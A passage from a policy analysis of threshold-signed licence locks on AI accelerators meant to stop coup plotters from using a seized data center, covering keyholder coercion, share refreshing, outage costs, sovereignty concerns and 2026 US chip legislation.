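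Locking the chips and protecting the weights are worth doing together. An occupier who copies the weights gains little without spare chips to run them on, and one who unlocks the chips but lacks the weights has to make do with models that anyone can download.

### A week and five years

Designers can make the allowance clock as short as they like. With hourly licences that also expire by time, the accelerators would stop on the first morning, long before the coup would count as a success under Powell and Thyne's definition. Stopping them early matters mainly because it keeps the new rulers from using the machines later.

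The later period is much longer. According to *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, leaders who take power in a coup stay in office for about 5.4 years on average. Leaders who stage an autocoup, in which someone already in office seizes more power or refuses to leave, average about 10.8 years. These averages combine rulers who fell within months with others who lasted for decades. An occupier who stretches a one-day licence to 9.6 days covers about half a percent of 5.4 years, and one who stretches a weekly licence to 70 days covers less than 4 percent. Thirty stacked one-day licences, stretched at the same rate, would cover only about 15 percent.

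How long a hardware lock protects the chips depends on how quickly attackers can break it, and there is little evidence on that. A firmware lock might last days or weeks against competent engineers. Off-switch blocks might last for years, or a single design flaw might let attackers defeat them in an afternoon. No published test rules out either outcome.

A lock can be useful even if the rulers outlast it, because new accelerators make old ones obsolete for frontier development within about four years. A lock that held that long would deny an average coup leader most of the hardware's value for building advanced models. It would do less to prevent surveillance, and the rulers would have those four years to find someone willing to sell them chips without a lock.

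## Which keyholders can still refuse after a seizure?

However well the hardware works, a lock on the chips stops an occupier only while enough keyholders withhold their signatures. Three of them refused at the invented site, but nobody had yet arrested, bribed or replaced them. Proposals to share the power to disable chips among several countries exist only as concepts, as Ansari notes, so the choice of keyholders is still open. Three questions help to judge each candidate:

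1. Does the chip need this holder's signature? A voting keyholder fails here, because an occupier can take over whatever counts the votes.
2. Are the holder and the key share both out of the occupier's reach? Soldiers can use a share from an office safe without its owner, and they can force an owner to unlock a share in another city.
3. Will the holder go on refusing? Some holders will never meet a soldier but may find after half a year that signing has become the easier choice.

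The occupiers can reach more keyholders as the coup advances. A battalion that holds only the data center can reach few people beyond the shift staff. If its commanders hold the capital a week later, they can reach every ministry, court and company office in the country. Designers should plan for the second situation, because captured compute is most useful to plotters in the months after they win.

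| Candidate | Does the chip need its signature at the invented site? | Out of reach? | Will it go on refusing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site staff | Only if they keep the operator's share | No | Some would, at great personal risk |
| Company directors | Yes, through the board's share | Only those abroad | Doubtful, with employees and property to protect |
| Regulator | Yes | No | Until the new rulers replace its head |
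| Court | Yes | No | A judge might, but a purged court might not |
| Legislature | No, it has no share | No, though its members are hard to catch all at once | Its members may be divided |
| Armed forces | Yes, through the defence ministry | No, and they may be the occupier | Assume not |
| Chip designer abroad | Yes, and it may also control the firmware | Mostly | While its own government wants it to |
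| Allied government | Yes | Yes | While refusal suits its foreign policy |
| International body | No, it has no share | Yes | Depends on its member states |
| Electricity and network suppliers | No | Usually not | Until soldiers reach the control room |

### Holders inside the country

Site staff are the worst people to trust with a key share. Thousands of workers at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant refused to work for Rosatom, but an occupier needs an engineer's labour every day and a key share only once. A shift manager who gives up a smartcard and its PIN at gunpoint can't undo that by refusing to cooperate later.

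Directors are harder to round up, and some may live abroad. A director who holds the board's share in another country is personally safe. But the board may still sign to protect employees in the occupied building or, less defensibly, because idle accelerators earn nothing.

Dismissing an official doesn't by itself transfer their key share. A decree can replace the head of the regulator in an afternoon, and the successor takes over the office and any signing device in it. But the successor can't sign if the old head has destroyed the share or left the country with it. Few officials would do either in time, because they would have to act within hours, probably before they knew whether the coup would succeed.

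Judges are used to refusing governments, so the court officer might hold out longer than the other domestic keyholders, but the court as an institution may not. After the 1999 coup in Pakistan, the military government made judges swear a new oath. The chief justice and several colleagues refused and lost their seats, and a few months later the remaining judges upheld the coup.

A key share is only a number, so a legislature could split its share again, for instance among 21 members so that any 11 can use it together. To use the share, soldiers would have to catch or persuade 11 members, even if they had closed the parliament building. The split gives less protection if the plotters belong to a party with 11 of the 21 members.

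The defence ministry's key share should count as captured from the start. The soldiers may be acting on the minister's orders, and if they aren't, they probably seized the ministry before the data center.

The five domestic keyholders at the invented site are independent of one another in peacetime, but after a successful coup they may act as one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes a similar point about treaties, where a state could split its votes among several independent representatives but would have an incentive to make them vote as a bloc. The same paper mentions operating licences issued by the government of the country where the device is meant to be used. After a coup, that design would give the new rulers the only key they need. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for large-scale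 AI development, would let either a national regulator or a treaty body issue the licences. The two issuers may work almost equally well for a pause, but only the treaty body is likely to be beyond the new rulers' reach after a coup.

### Holders abroad

The armed forces can't reach the chip designer unless it has offices or staff in the country, but the designer may not want to hold a key. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* argues that kill switches "create single points of failure". A k-of-n rule, under which no single party can switch anything off, answers part of that objection but doesn't make the product easier to sell. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) suggests that chipmakers should probably not decide on licences, because they have a conflict of interest and might approve a customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal.

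A chip designer also has to obey its own government, and Anthropic's response to the 2026 directive suggests how quickly a company may comply. If the allied government is also the designer's home government, it effectively controls both foreign shares at the invented site. That government may have reasons to welcome the coup, or may have helped plan it.

No single authority controls an international body, but its many members may disagree. The country where the coup took place may be a member, and its new rulers will want to send a delegate. If the body needs a vote to stop signing licences, it would probably be too slow when those licences last only a day. If it needs a vote to continue signing, it would stop in time, but it would also stop whenever its members quarrelled about something else.

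*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study of treaty verification, describes another arrangement for states that dislike foreign vetoes. A known set of the state's own chips would approve licence requests, and foreign inspectors would monitor communication with those chips. The inspectors would learn what was being licensed but could not refuse it. After a coup, the new rulers could take control of the approving chips, and the inspectors could only report that the chips were being used.

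### Power and network suppliers

The company that supplies the site's 100 megawatts has no key share, but with the off-switch design it can erase the signed allowance by cutting the power for long enough. The decision is easier if the site has its own feed from the grid, because the company can then cut the power without blacking out the neighboring town. The company can do this only until the plotters reach its control room.

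Power cuts work best when the keyholders also refuse to sign new licences. An occupier with five shares can sign the licences itself, so a power cut alone delays it only for as long as signing takes. If the keyholders refuse but the power stays on, the occupier can still use up to a full allowance. If the electricity company cuts the power on the first morning and the keyholders then refuse, the chips don't start again, even if the soldiers take over the grid by the afternoon.

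A network supplier has much less leverage, because a full set of licence requests from the invented site fits on a memory stick. Petrie suggests that a legitimate owner could renew licences during an outage by using satellite links or physically carrying storage devices, and an occupier could do the same. Cutting the outside connection would still stop distant customers, or distant branches of the new government, from using a model that runs there.

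### How many shares can an occupier capture?

Five of the seven keyholders at the invented site are in the country: the board, the operator, the regulator, the court officer and the defence ministry. The rule requires five signatures, so plotters who control the country can sign every licence themselves, even if the cryptography works perfectly.

Suppose the scheme's designers replace the site operator and the regulator with two more holders abroad. The occupier can then reach only three of the five shares it needs, so the lock holds. But the four holders abroad are also one share short, so they can't sign licences for other sites that use the same key, and the accelerators there will stop too. Lowering the threshold from five to four solves this, because the holders abroad can then sign without the occupier's three shares becoming enough.

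In general, let n be the number of shares, k the number needed to sign, and r the number the occupier has captured. There are two conditions:

- The occupier can't sign if r < k.
- The other holders can still sign if n − r ≥ k.

Both conditions can hold only if r + 1 ≤ n − r, meaning the holders out of reach outnumber those within reach. No threshold would have met both for the original list, which had five holders in the country and two abroad. Blocking the occupier would have required a threshold of at least six, but the two foreign holders could have signed only with a threshold of two or less. When the holders out of reach are the majority, k = r + 1 meets both conditions.

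An occupier can also use captured shares to block everyone else. By the earlier formula, this takes n − k + 1 shares, or three under a five-of-seven rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the number as n − k, which is one too few. If the occupier destroys three shares, the returning government can never license those chips again, because the off-switch's public key is part of the circuit and can't be replaced. Under a four-of-seven rule, the four foreign holders could still restart the site. Petrie recommends a separate key for each batch of chips to limit the damage from a stolen key. Separate keys would also keep the loss of one key from stopping chips at other sites.

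These conditions assume that every holder abroad refuses the occupier and answers everyone else. Under the four-of-seven rule, the occupier reaches the threshold if even one foreign holder gives in. To allow for d holders who give in and u who don't respond, the conditions become r + d < k and n − r − u ≥ k, so n must be at least 2r + d + u + 1. With three captured shares, one holder who gives in and one who doesn't respond, the system needs nine holders, six of them abroad, and a threshold of five.

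| Keyholders | Signatures needed | Within reach | Out of reach | Can the occupier sign? | Can the others sign? | Foreign holders the occupier must win over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original seven | 5 | 5 | 2 | Yes | No | 0 |
| Operator and regulator replaced | 5 | 3 | 4 | No | No | 2 |
| The same seven, lower threshold | 4 | 3 | 4 | No | Yes | 1 |
| Nine, with six abroad | 5 | 3 | 6 | No | Yes | 2 |

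This works only if the two replacement keyholders are independent of each other, because two subsidiaries of the same foreign company would in effect be one holder with two shares.

### Coercion and its remedies

Each holder's computer signs licences under a standing instruction, so the holder's silence counts as consent. If soldiers seize the site while the foreign holders are asleep, the holders' computers will still sign the next licence. The instruction should therefore expire too, perhaps every day, unless the holder renews it. With hourly licences and daily instructions, the site could run for up to about 25 hours after the seizure if the holders did nothing.

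A domestic holder, such as the court officer, could keep the share in a signing device abroad. Soldiers who searched the officer's home would find nothing to copy, but they could still force the officer to log in and approve licences. The device therefore needs a rule that the officer can't satisfy under guard, such as appearing in person in the other country or getting a second approval from a trustee there. If the trustee can veto the officer's approvals, the signature also depends on the trustee, so the three questions apply to the trustee too.

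The holders can also refresh the shares, which makes captured ones useless while the public key stays the same. In the earlier example, the key was 7, the height of a line at position 0, and the three shares were 10, 2 and 5. The holders now add a second line that starts at height 0 and rises by 4 with each step. It adds 4, 8 and 12 to the shares, which become 3, 10 and 6 after removing multiples of 11. The height at position 0 is still 7, so any two new shares produce the same signatures as before. But combining an old share with a new one gives the wrong key. For example, the old 10 at position 1 and the new 10 at position 2 lie on a flat line whose height at position 0 is 10. In a real protocol, each holder contributes a random part of the second line, so nobody knows all of it.

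Under the four-of-seven rule, the occupier has three shares and needs only one foreign holder to give in. If the four foreign holders refresh their shares among themselves and destroy the old ones, the captured shares become worthless and the occupier needs all four to give in. The four can then issue new shares to three replacements. Under a five-of-seven rule, they can't bring in replacements, because that takes five old shares. They could still make the captured shares worthless, but then nobody could ever sign again.

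A foreign holder who secretly keeps an old share can still combine it with the three captured shares. Refreshing the shares protects against people who give in later, but not against someone who was already helping the plotters. It also works only if the chip checks one combined signature. Porechna points out that when a system counts separate signatures, a leaked key stays leaked until someone changes the public key. Nobody can change the public keys in a chip that has all seven built into its circuit.

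Bitcoin owners already use delays to protect against theft. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (Swambo, 2022) presents a vault design in which every withdrawal has to wait for a set period, during which the owner, or an automated server that watches the account, can reject it. The wait applies even if a thief forces the owner to approve the withdrawal.

At an occupied data center, any delay has to come before the keyholder releases a signature, because the occupier can keep a later cancellation from reaching the chips. Bitcoin's public ledger, by contrast, can carry a rejection past the thief. The signing devices abroad would wait, say, two days before releasing a signature, giving the other holders time to raise an alarm. If this applied to routine licences, around 860 accelerators would be idle at any time, since about 54 servers of eight accelerators would restart each day at the rate of interruptions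 estimated earlier. That is less than 1 percent of the site, but a site-wide power cut would stop all of it for two days. It makes more sense to delay only rare requests, such as replacing a keyholder or restoring a lost share.

A duress signal is a code that appears to approve a request but secretly warns the other holders. It can make the device abroad alert them and put the request in a queue. It can't produce a fake signature, because the occupier's engineers can check any signature against the public key within a second. The soldiers will believe the request is queued only if approvals normally take a while. The signal doesn't protect the holder once the soldiers realise what has happened. Its main use is to tell the holders abroad that a share is no longer safe, so that they can refresh theirs.

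### Who can change the lock?

A designer also has to ask who could make a keyholder's signature unnecessary. On today's chips, as with the firmware lock described earlier, this is usually whoever signs the firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA accelerators, reports that in protected mode these chips run a firmware component only if a trusted authority has signed it.

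The signing authority may depend on another key. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) reports that carmakers commonly use a root key to authorise intermediate keys, which sign the firmware. Someone who steals a signing key can put validly signed malicious firmware into a whole fleet of cars. If accelerators work the same way, the seven holders at the invented site must contend with both the employee who signs updates and whoever can appoint that employee. Petrie's 2024 paper also warns that an insider at the manufacturer could create modified firmware without anyone stealing a key.

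There are a few ways to remove this override:

- Make the keyholders' public key part of the circuit, as in the embedded off-switch, though nobody could then expel a group that had captured enough shares.
- Transfer the power to approve firmware from the manufacturer to a chosen verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that revoking the manufacturer's keys might make this feasible. The verifier could be the same seven holders.
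- Require k of n signatures for each firmware update, as Petrie and Aarne propose for flexHEG.

Petrie and Aarne would also let the number of signatures vary with the type of update, so that adjusting a setting within a fixed range might need fewer than replacing the whole system. This is convenient in peacetime but makes the lock easier for an occupier to weaken. If the chips may do a small amount of work without a licence, and three signatures are enough to raise that amount, an occupier with three captured shares could raise it to the top of its range, even if a licence needed four signatures. An update can also change who approves later updates, so a single valid one could remove all the foreign holders. The condition r < k should therefore use the smallest number of signatures that can weaken the lock in any way, including through the recovery of lost shares.

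Expiring firmware has a similar weak point. Besides extension by a majority of approvers, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers letting a single approver extend the current version's life. New rulers who had inherited their country's approval key could then keep that version running indefinitely. The majority rule would stop them if most of the approvers were abroad and willing to refuse.

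Petrie warns that owners who skip later firmware updates can exploit a flaw in one released version indefinitely, and an occupier could do the same. Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence name the oldest firmware version it will work with. Keyholders would have to insist on this before a coup, because soldiers would have no reason to install a fix afterwards.

Petrie and colleagues leave open who should set the rules on a flexHEG device. The options range from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. If the owner sets the rules, anyone who takes over the company can change them, and the foreign keyholders can refuse only until someone does.

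### Which government is asking?

Suppose that on the third day, the allied government's licence office receives a message from the defence ministry's usual address asking it to keep signing, and another from the ousted prime minister, who is in hiding, asking it to stop. Both senders claim to speak for the lawful government.

Banks have faced this problem with a country's money. Reuters reported that Myanmar's generals tried to move about $1 billion from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York a few days after their coup in February 2021. The bank's safeguards held up the request, and American officials then stalled until a presidential order gave them the legal power to block it. Nobody had to decide who governed Myanmar before refusing, because a delay was enough to stop the transfer.

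Two rival boards of Venezuela's central bank, one appointed by Nicolás Maduro and the other by the opposition leader Juan Guaidó, went to court in Britain over gold worth nearly $2 billion in the Bank of England. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that British courts had to accept the British government's decision to recognise Guaidó as interim president. A foreign company with a key share would probably follow its own government's view in the same way. The company wouldn't have to judge which government was legitimate, which it isn't equipped to do, but diplomats would then decide how it used the share.

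Recognition by other states is a poor test of whom to sign for when the president seizes power. A president who sends troops into the data center and then stays in office after their term ends already had that recognition, and may keep it for years. A keyholder who signs for the recognised government would then be signing for the occupier.

The keyholders would do better to ask how the site's current managers came to control it. They could agree in writing to stop signing if armed forces enter the site without a court order, or if any domestic holder is out of contact for two days. Neither rule would require them to decide who is president. Plotters would try to satisfy the rules on paper, and a purged court like Pakistan's could issue the order. The agreement might therefore require the original court officer to confirm the order in person, in a country the plotters don't control.

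If the ousted government still holds another data center, it might also ask for licences to use the chips there to run its communications or plan its return. A keyholder who stops signing licences for everyone treats the two sides alike, but this affects them unequally if only one needs the accelerators.

### Refusal after several months

The Venezuelan gold stayed in London even after the opposition dissolved Guaidó's interim government at the end of 2022. At the United Nations, the ambassador of Myanmar's ousted government kept the country's seat for years after the coup because the credentials committee kept postponing a decision. These cases suggest that foreign institutions can refuse for a long time when refusing requires no action. Withholding a licence also requires no action if standing instructions to issue licences expire.

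A data center puts more pressure on the people who refuse than gold in a vault does. Hospitals, banks and tax offices may depend on it, and its customers will blame the foreign holders for each week of outage. Accelerators also lose value while they sit idle, so the owner and its lenders will want them running again. If the new rulers release some prisoners and promise an election, an allied government that wants to trade with them has an excuse to sign. (Resentment of a foreign veto may help them too, even among people who opposed the coup.)

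The holders' first concession may be small, such as licensing a thousand accelerators, or 1 percent of the site, for hospitals. But unless the scheme approves each job separately, the new rulers could use the same accelerators to process phone records.

A holder might also sign in secret. A combined signature doesn't show which shares produced it, so if the site is still drawing 100 megawatts after its allowance should have run out, the other holders may suspect that an ally signed but be unable to prove which one did. Petrie and Aarne think proving a party did not sign something would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains its key. Using separate signatures instead would identify the signer if somebody obtained a copy of the licence, but the holders would lose the ability to refresh their shares.

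Keyholders can make their refusal more durable by publicly agreeing beforehand on what would end it, such as an election that named outside observers accept. A foreign ministry that wanted to resume signing early would then have to break a published promise. The refusal needs a way to end because a later government may be lawful even though it inherited the building from plotters. Without such an agreement, the lock opens when enough holders change their minds. In the nine-holder arrangement, two of the six foreign holders are enough. Under the four-of-seven rule, one of four is enough if the holders never refreshed their shares.

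## What does such a lock cost when there is no coup?

The hypothetical site might run for thirty years without any attempt to seize it, but its accelerators would still stop whenever the keyholders' signatures failed to arrive for any reason. A similar failure, with no attack involved, happened in December 2018, when a digital certificate expired in software from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson. About 32 million users of Britain's O2 phone network lost mobile data for most of a day.

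### When the signatures don't arrive

Licences that last for days, as Petrie recommends, give the owner time to repair a broken link. But a chip can't distinguish an accidental cable cut from one made by soldiers, so a licence that keeps it running for three days after an accident would also let an occupier run the site at full speed for three days.

Suppose the chips renew so often that they are nearly full when the link fails, and that an hour on one accelerator sells for $2 (an assumed price):

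| Most work a chip may have in hand | A six-hour failure stops the site for | A three-day failure stops the site for | Lost sales in the three-day failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hour | 5 hours | 71 hours | $14.2 million |
| One day | No time | 48 hours | $9.6 million |
| Three days | No time | No time | Almost none |
| One week | No time | No time | Almost none |

The entries read "almost none" because servers that restart during the failure lose their allowance. At the interruption rate assumed earlier, this would affect about 1,300 accelerators over three days.

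At $2 an hour the whole site would sell about $1.75 billion of computing a year, so even the $9.6 million loss is roughly half a percent of annual sales. An owner could absorb that loss once a decade. A hospital whose software runs on the site might not be able to cope with the outage, and it has no say in how long the licence lasts.

Closing the gaps that help an occupier also makes things harder for the owner. If the link breaks, an owner with a day's allowance could keep the most urgent tenth of the work going for ten days. But to stop an occupier from doing the same, the licences should also expire after a fixed time, even if some of the allowance is unused, and then the owner couldn't stretch it either.

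A courier with a memory stick can get around many network failures. With a one-day allowance, this is probably enough for a cut cable. It doesn't help if the fault is in the keyholders' own signing computers.

Power failures are worse, because the off-switch allowance returns to zero when a chip restarts. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost electricity for most of a day, along with much of their phone service. If a site's generators failed in such a blackout, it would need a billion signatures to restart and would have to request them by satellite. Petrie also suggests circuits that wipe the allowance when they detect a deliberate voltage disturbance. If these circuits were too sensitive, an ordinary dip in the supply would also wipe the allowance.

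Suppose there is a coup, and loyal troops retake the building on the twelfth day. The returning government needs the same signatures the occupier needed. Some domestic holders may be dead or in hiding. If the holders have agreed to stop signing when armed forces enter without a court order, that rule also applies to the loyal troops unless it makes an exception for them. The holders abroad will want to be sure the coup is over, and they may want engineers to inspect the machines for anything the occupier left behind. This could take weeks, during which the government could not use the site to help restore order.

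### Lost and stolen keys

NVIDIA's main public objection to kill switches, mentioned earlier, is that attackers can use them. At the invented site, attackers wouldn't have to enter the building. Under the five-of-seven rule, anyone who breaks into three holders' signing computers and shuts them down can stop all 100,000 accelerators. If the holders all run the same signing software, one bug could be enough. Petrie accepts part of the objection, and one of the design's stated goals is to prevent attackers from using the security blocks to stop lawful work, leak data or alter results.

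A quorum guards against a single theft but not against a mistake in the hardware. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones with a key for the police, and split each chip's key between two agencies so that neither could listen alone. A year later the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could fool the chip and encrypt their calls without giving the police a usable way in. Splitting the key had no bearing on this, because the mistake was in the chip's own check. (The flaw let people escape the scheme. It didn't let criminals abuse it, so it's a better warning about occupiers than about hackers.)

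Ordinary carelessness may be a larger risk than theft. Suppose each holder has a one-in-twenty chance of losing a share before anyone next checks, and the losses are independent. The chance that the chips can never be licensed again then depends on the rule:

- One holder with the whole key: 5 percent.
- All seven must sign: about 30 percent.
- Five of seven: about 0.4 percent.
- Four of seven: about 0.02 percent.

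If an accelerator costs $30,000, again an assumption, the site's chips are worth $3 billion, and 0.4 percent is a high risk to accept from a clerical accident. One backup of each share, with the same chance of loss, would reduce the five-of-seven risk to about one in two million. Petrie recommends several encrypted backups in different places.

Backups weaken the lock only if the occupier can get at them. If a court officer keeps a share in a device abroad and a copy in a bank at home, the occupier can reach the copy. Encrypting it is safer, but the occupier can force the officer to reveal the password. Backups should therefore stay on the same side of the border as the best-protected copy, even though one foreign government could then seize both.

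Another common reply is to publish the design, so that buyers can check it for a hidden second way to switch the chips off. Petrie thinks outsiders can trust the system only after a detailed investigation of the design, the manufacturing and how keys get into the chips. This would include taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing the circuits. Publication would help an occupier's engineers somewhat by showing where the blocks are. But a state that planned ahead could learn the same by taking a chip apart, so publication seems worth the small loss.

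The licence requests create a different security problem, because a tampered chip could use them to smuggle out pieces of a model. The requests consist of random numbers, which nobody outside the building can distinguish from encrypted data. Petrie acknowledges that this may worry operators of air-gapped data centers, which have no outside network connection. At 16 gigabytes a request, a terabyte of model weights would fit into 63 requests, or about two months of daily licences.

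The lock also conflicts with the limit on outgoing data that would protect the weights from theft. At one megabit a second, a single request would take more than 35 hours to leave the building, so the site could not keep up with daily licences. The chips could avoid this by sending short summaries, but they would then need the extra checking circuitry described earlier.

### Keys held abroad

Ansari counts sovereignty concerns among the main threats to compute governance, and Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power among its risks. A lock strong enough to survive a nationwide coup has most of its keyholders abroad, and they can also shut down the country's largest computer over a trade dispute when there is no coup.

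No arrangement of shares removes this problem, because a lawful government and an occupier who has captured the domestic keyholders hold the same shares. With nine holders, six of them foreign, and a threshold of five, an occupier must win over two foreign holders, while it takes five foreign refusals to block a lawful government. If the threshold rises to six, the occupier must win over three, but four refusals are enough to block the government. With f foreign holders, the two numbers always add up to f + 1, so requiring an occupier to win over one more foreign holder means that one fewer refusal can block a lawful government.

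Requiring a quorum to refuse licences, as well as a quorum to approve them, therefore has a drawback. One way to write such a rule is to lower the threshold, as above. The other is to keep issuing signatures until a quorum of holders, voting on their computers abroad, decides to stop them. The lock would still work, but the occupier would get fresh licences until the holders voted to stop them. For a site on hourly licences, a two-day argument among six governments would undo most of the benefit.

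Buyers who dislike foreign keys may also look for chips without them. Sastry and colleagues list decoupling, in which countries build their own supply chains, as one way compute controls can defeat themselves. According to Ansari, hardware controls are feasible only while a few firms make nearly all advanced chips, and that period may end at about the time the controls are ready. A lock that annoyed enough governments could shorten that period.

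The most useful safeguard here, among those Sastry and colleagues propose, is to exempt small-scale computing, which limits the foreign holders' power to the few sites where it might be justified. An occupier would gain unlocked machines that could probably run the phone-records job, so the exemption does weaken the lock's protection against surveillance. But if hospitals and tax offices run on small unlocked clusters, their customers won't be pressing the foreign holders to sign after a coup, and the refusal to sign for the big site should last longer.

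They also want governments to revisit the controls periodically, which is awkward when the lock is built into the circuit. The keyholders can't permanently disable Petrie's off-switch by issuing one enormous licence, because the next restart would erase the licence. They would have to combine their shares and publish the secret key, so that anyone could sign licences. That would unlock every chip that uses the same key, and no later government could reverse it.

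### What chip makers and legislators have accepted

No chip maker has agreed to a lock with outside keyholders, and the US Congress isn't asking for one. In 2026, chip makers and Congress have instead moved towards knowing where the chips are.

NVIDIA published its refusal of kill switches in August 2025, days after China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks, including remote shutdown, in the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market. The company has shifted its position on tracking. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their accelerators for US government audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 accelerators. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and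 national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that three days after the announcement Huang, the company's head, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

The industry's statements about whether chip tracking is feasible are hard to reconcile. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking rules in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's staff told him in technical discussions that of course they could track the chips. They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the reporters' questions. Foster has an interest in the answer, but Fleet Intelligence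 suggests that he is right about the easier kinds of tracking.

The Chip Security Act is one of three chip bills that may become law inside the annual US defence bill. The other two would restrict sales of advanced chips and of chipmaking machines. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave all three bills the last approval they needed on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes this only as a first signal of support. As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the package. Beijing objected to all three bills in July, calling them a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

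Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, but the quoted text is fairly clear. Within a year of enactment, exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them. The Commerce Department could choose among several kinds, including periodic inspections and location signals. It would then have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. Rehman complains that the original bill had shorter deadlines and that predictable inspections give smugglers a chance to move chips.

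Soldiers who seize a data center don't move the chips, so a location signal from the hypothetical site would still correctly show all 100,000 accelerators where they should be. If the soldiers cut the cable, the missing signal would lead to a report to the Commerce Department, but probably some days after the coup was public. The rule also covers only exported chips, so it wouldn't apply to a site in the United States.

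A chip that can prove its identity to an auditor has one of the parts that licensing needs, but not the mechanism that makes the chip stop, which NVIDIA has refused to include.

### Doing without a lock

Since nobody has agreed to build the lock, governments that worry about a seizure will probably start with measures that don't touch the chips. One is to split the guards among several commands, for example soldiers at the fence, police at the doors and the operator's own staff at the power supply. Plotters would then have to recruit or defeat each group. Rulers have long used rival forces to prevent coups, with mixed results. Sudan's president Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces partly as a counterweight to the army. They helped remove him in 2019, and four years later they were fighting the army and holding Khartoum's data centers.

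Once the site has been seized, its guards can do little. Someone loyal may still reach the main breaker, but if the chips don't need licences to run, they will start again as soon as the power returns. Other forces can try to retake the building if they are willing to fight among the server racks.

A government could also spread its computing over several countries. If the invented site's 100,000 accelerators were split equally among five countries, a coup in one would capture a fifth of them, and the ousted government could keep working from the other four. Estonia already does this on a small scale, keeping copies of important state databases in a Luxembourg data center that has protections like an embassy's. Spreading the hardware is a good defence against denial, a defence Sudan's phone companies lacked at first. However, the occupier could use the captured accelerators for as long as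 they last, and 20,000 unlocked accelerators are plenty for surveillance.

Foreign sites also raise the sovereignty objection again, since the host government can close them or restrict who uses them from abroad. The United States is already writing such rules. NVIDIA says it is applying the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access worldwide, and according to Faisal, one of the three bills targets Chinese firms that use advanced chips in other countries' data centers. Large training runs are also hard to spread across sites because they need a fast network.

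The last option is to spread AI capability among many providers, so that no captured site holds the only copy of anything important. Sastry and colleagues include redistributing AI development across and within countries among the policies that control of compute makes possible, though they disagree about which of those policies are desirable. This option is most relevant to the hacking scenario in the report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, because an army's defenders have less to fear from a captured model if they can rent an equally good one from another company.

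Spreading dangerous models across several companies adds risk even when there is no coup, because each additional company could leak or misuse its model. During a coup, it doesn't stop the occupier from running the captured model against people who have no help from another provider, such as opposition members found in phone records. It also helps little if all the providers are in one capital city, where soldiers can visit each of them in turn.
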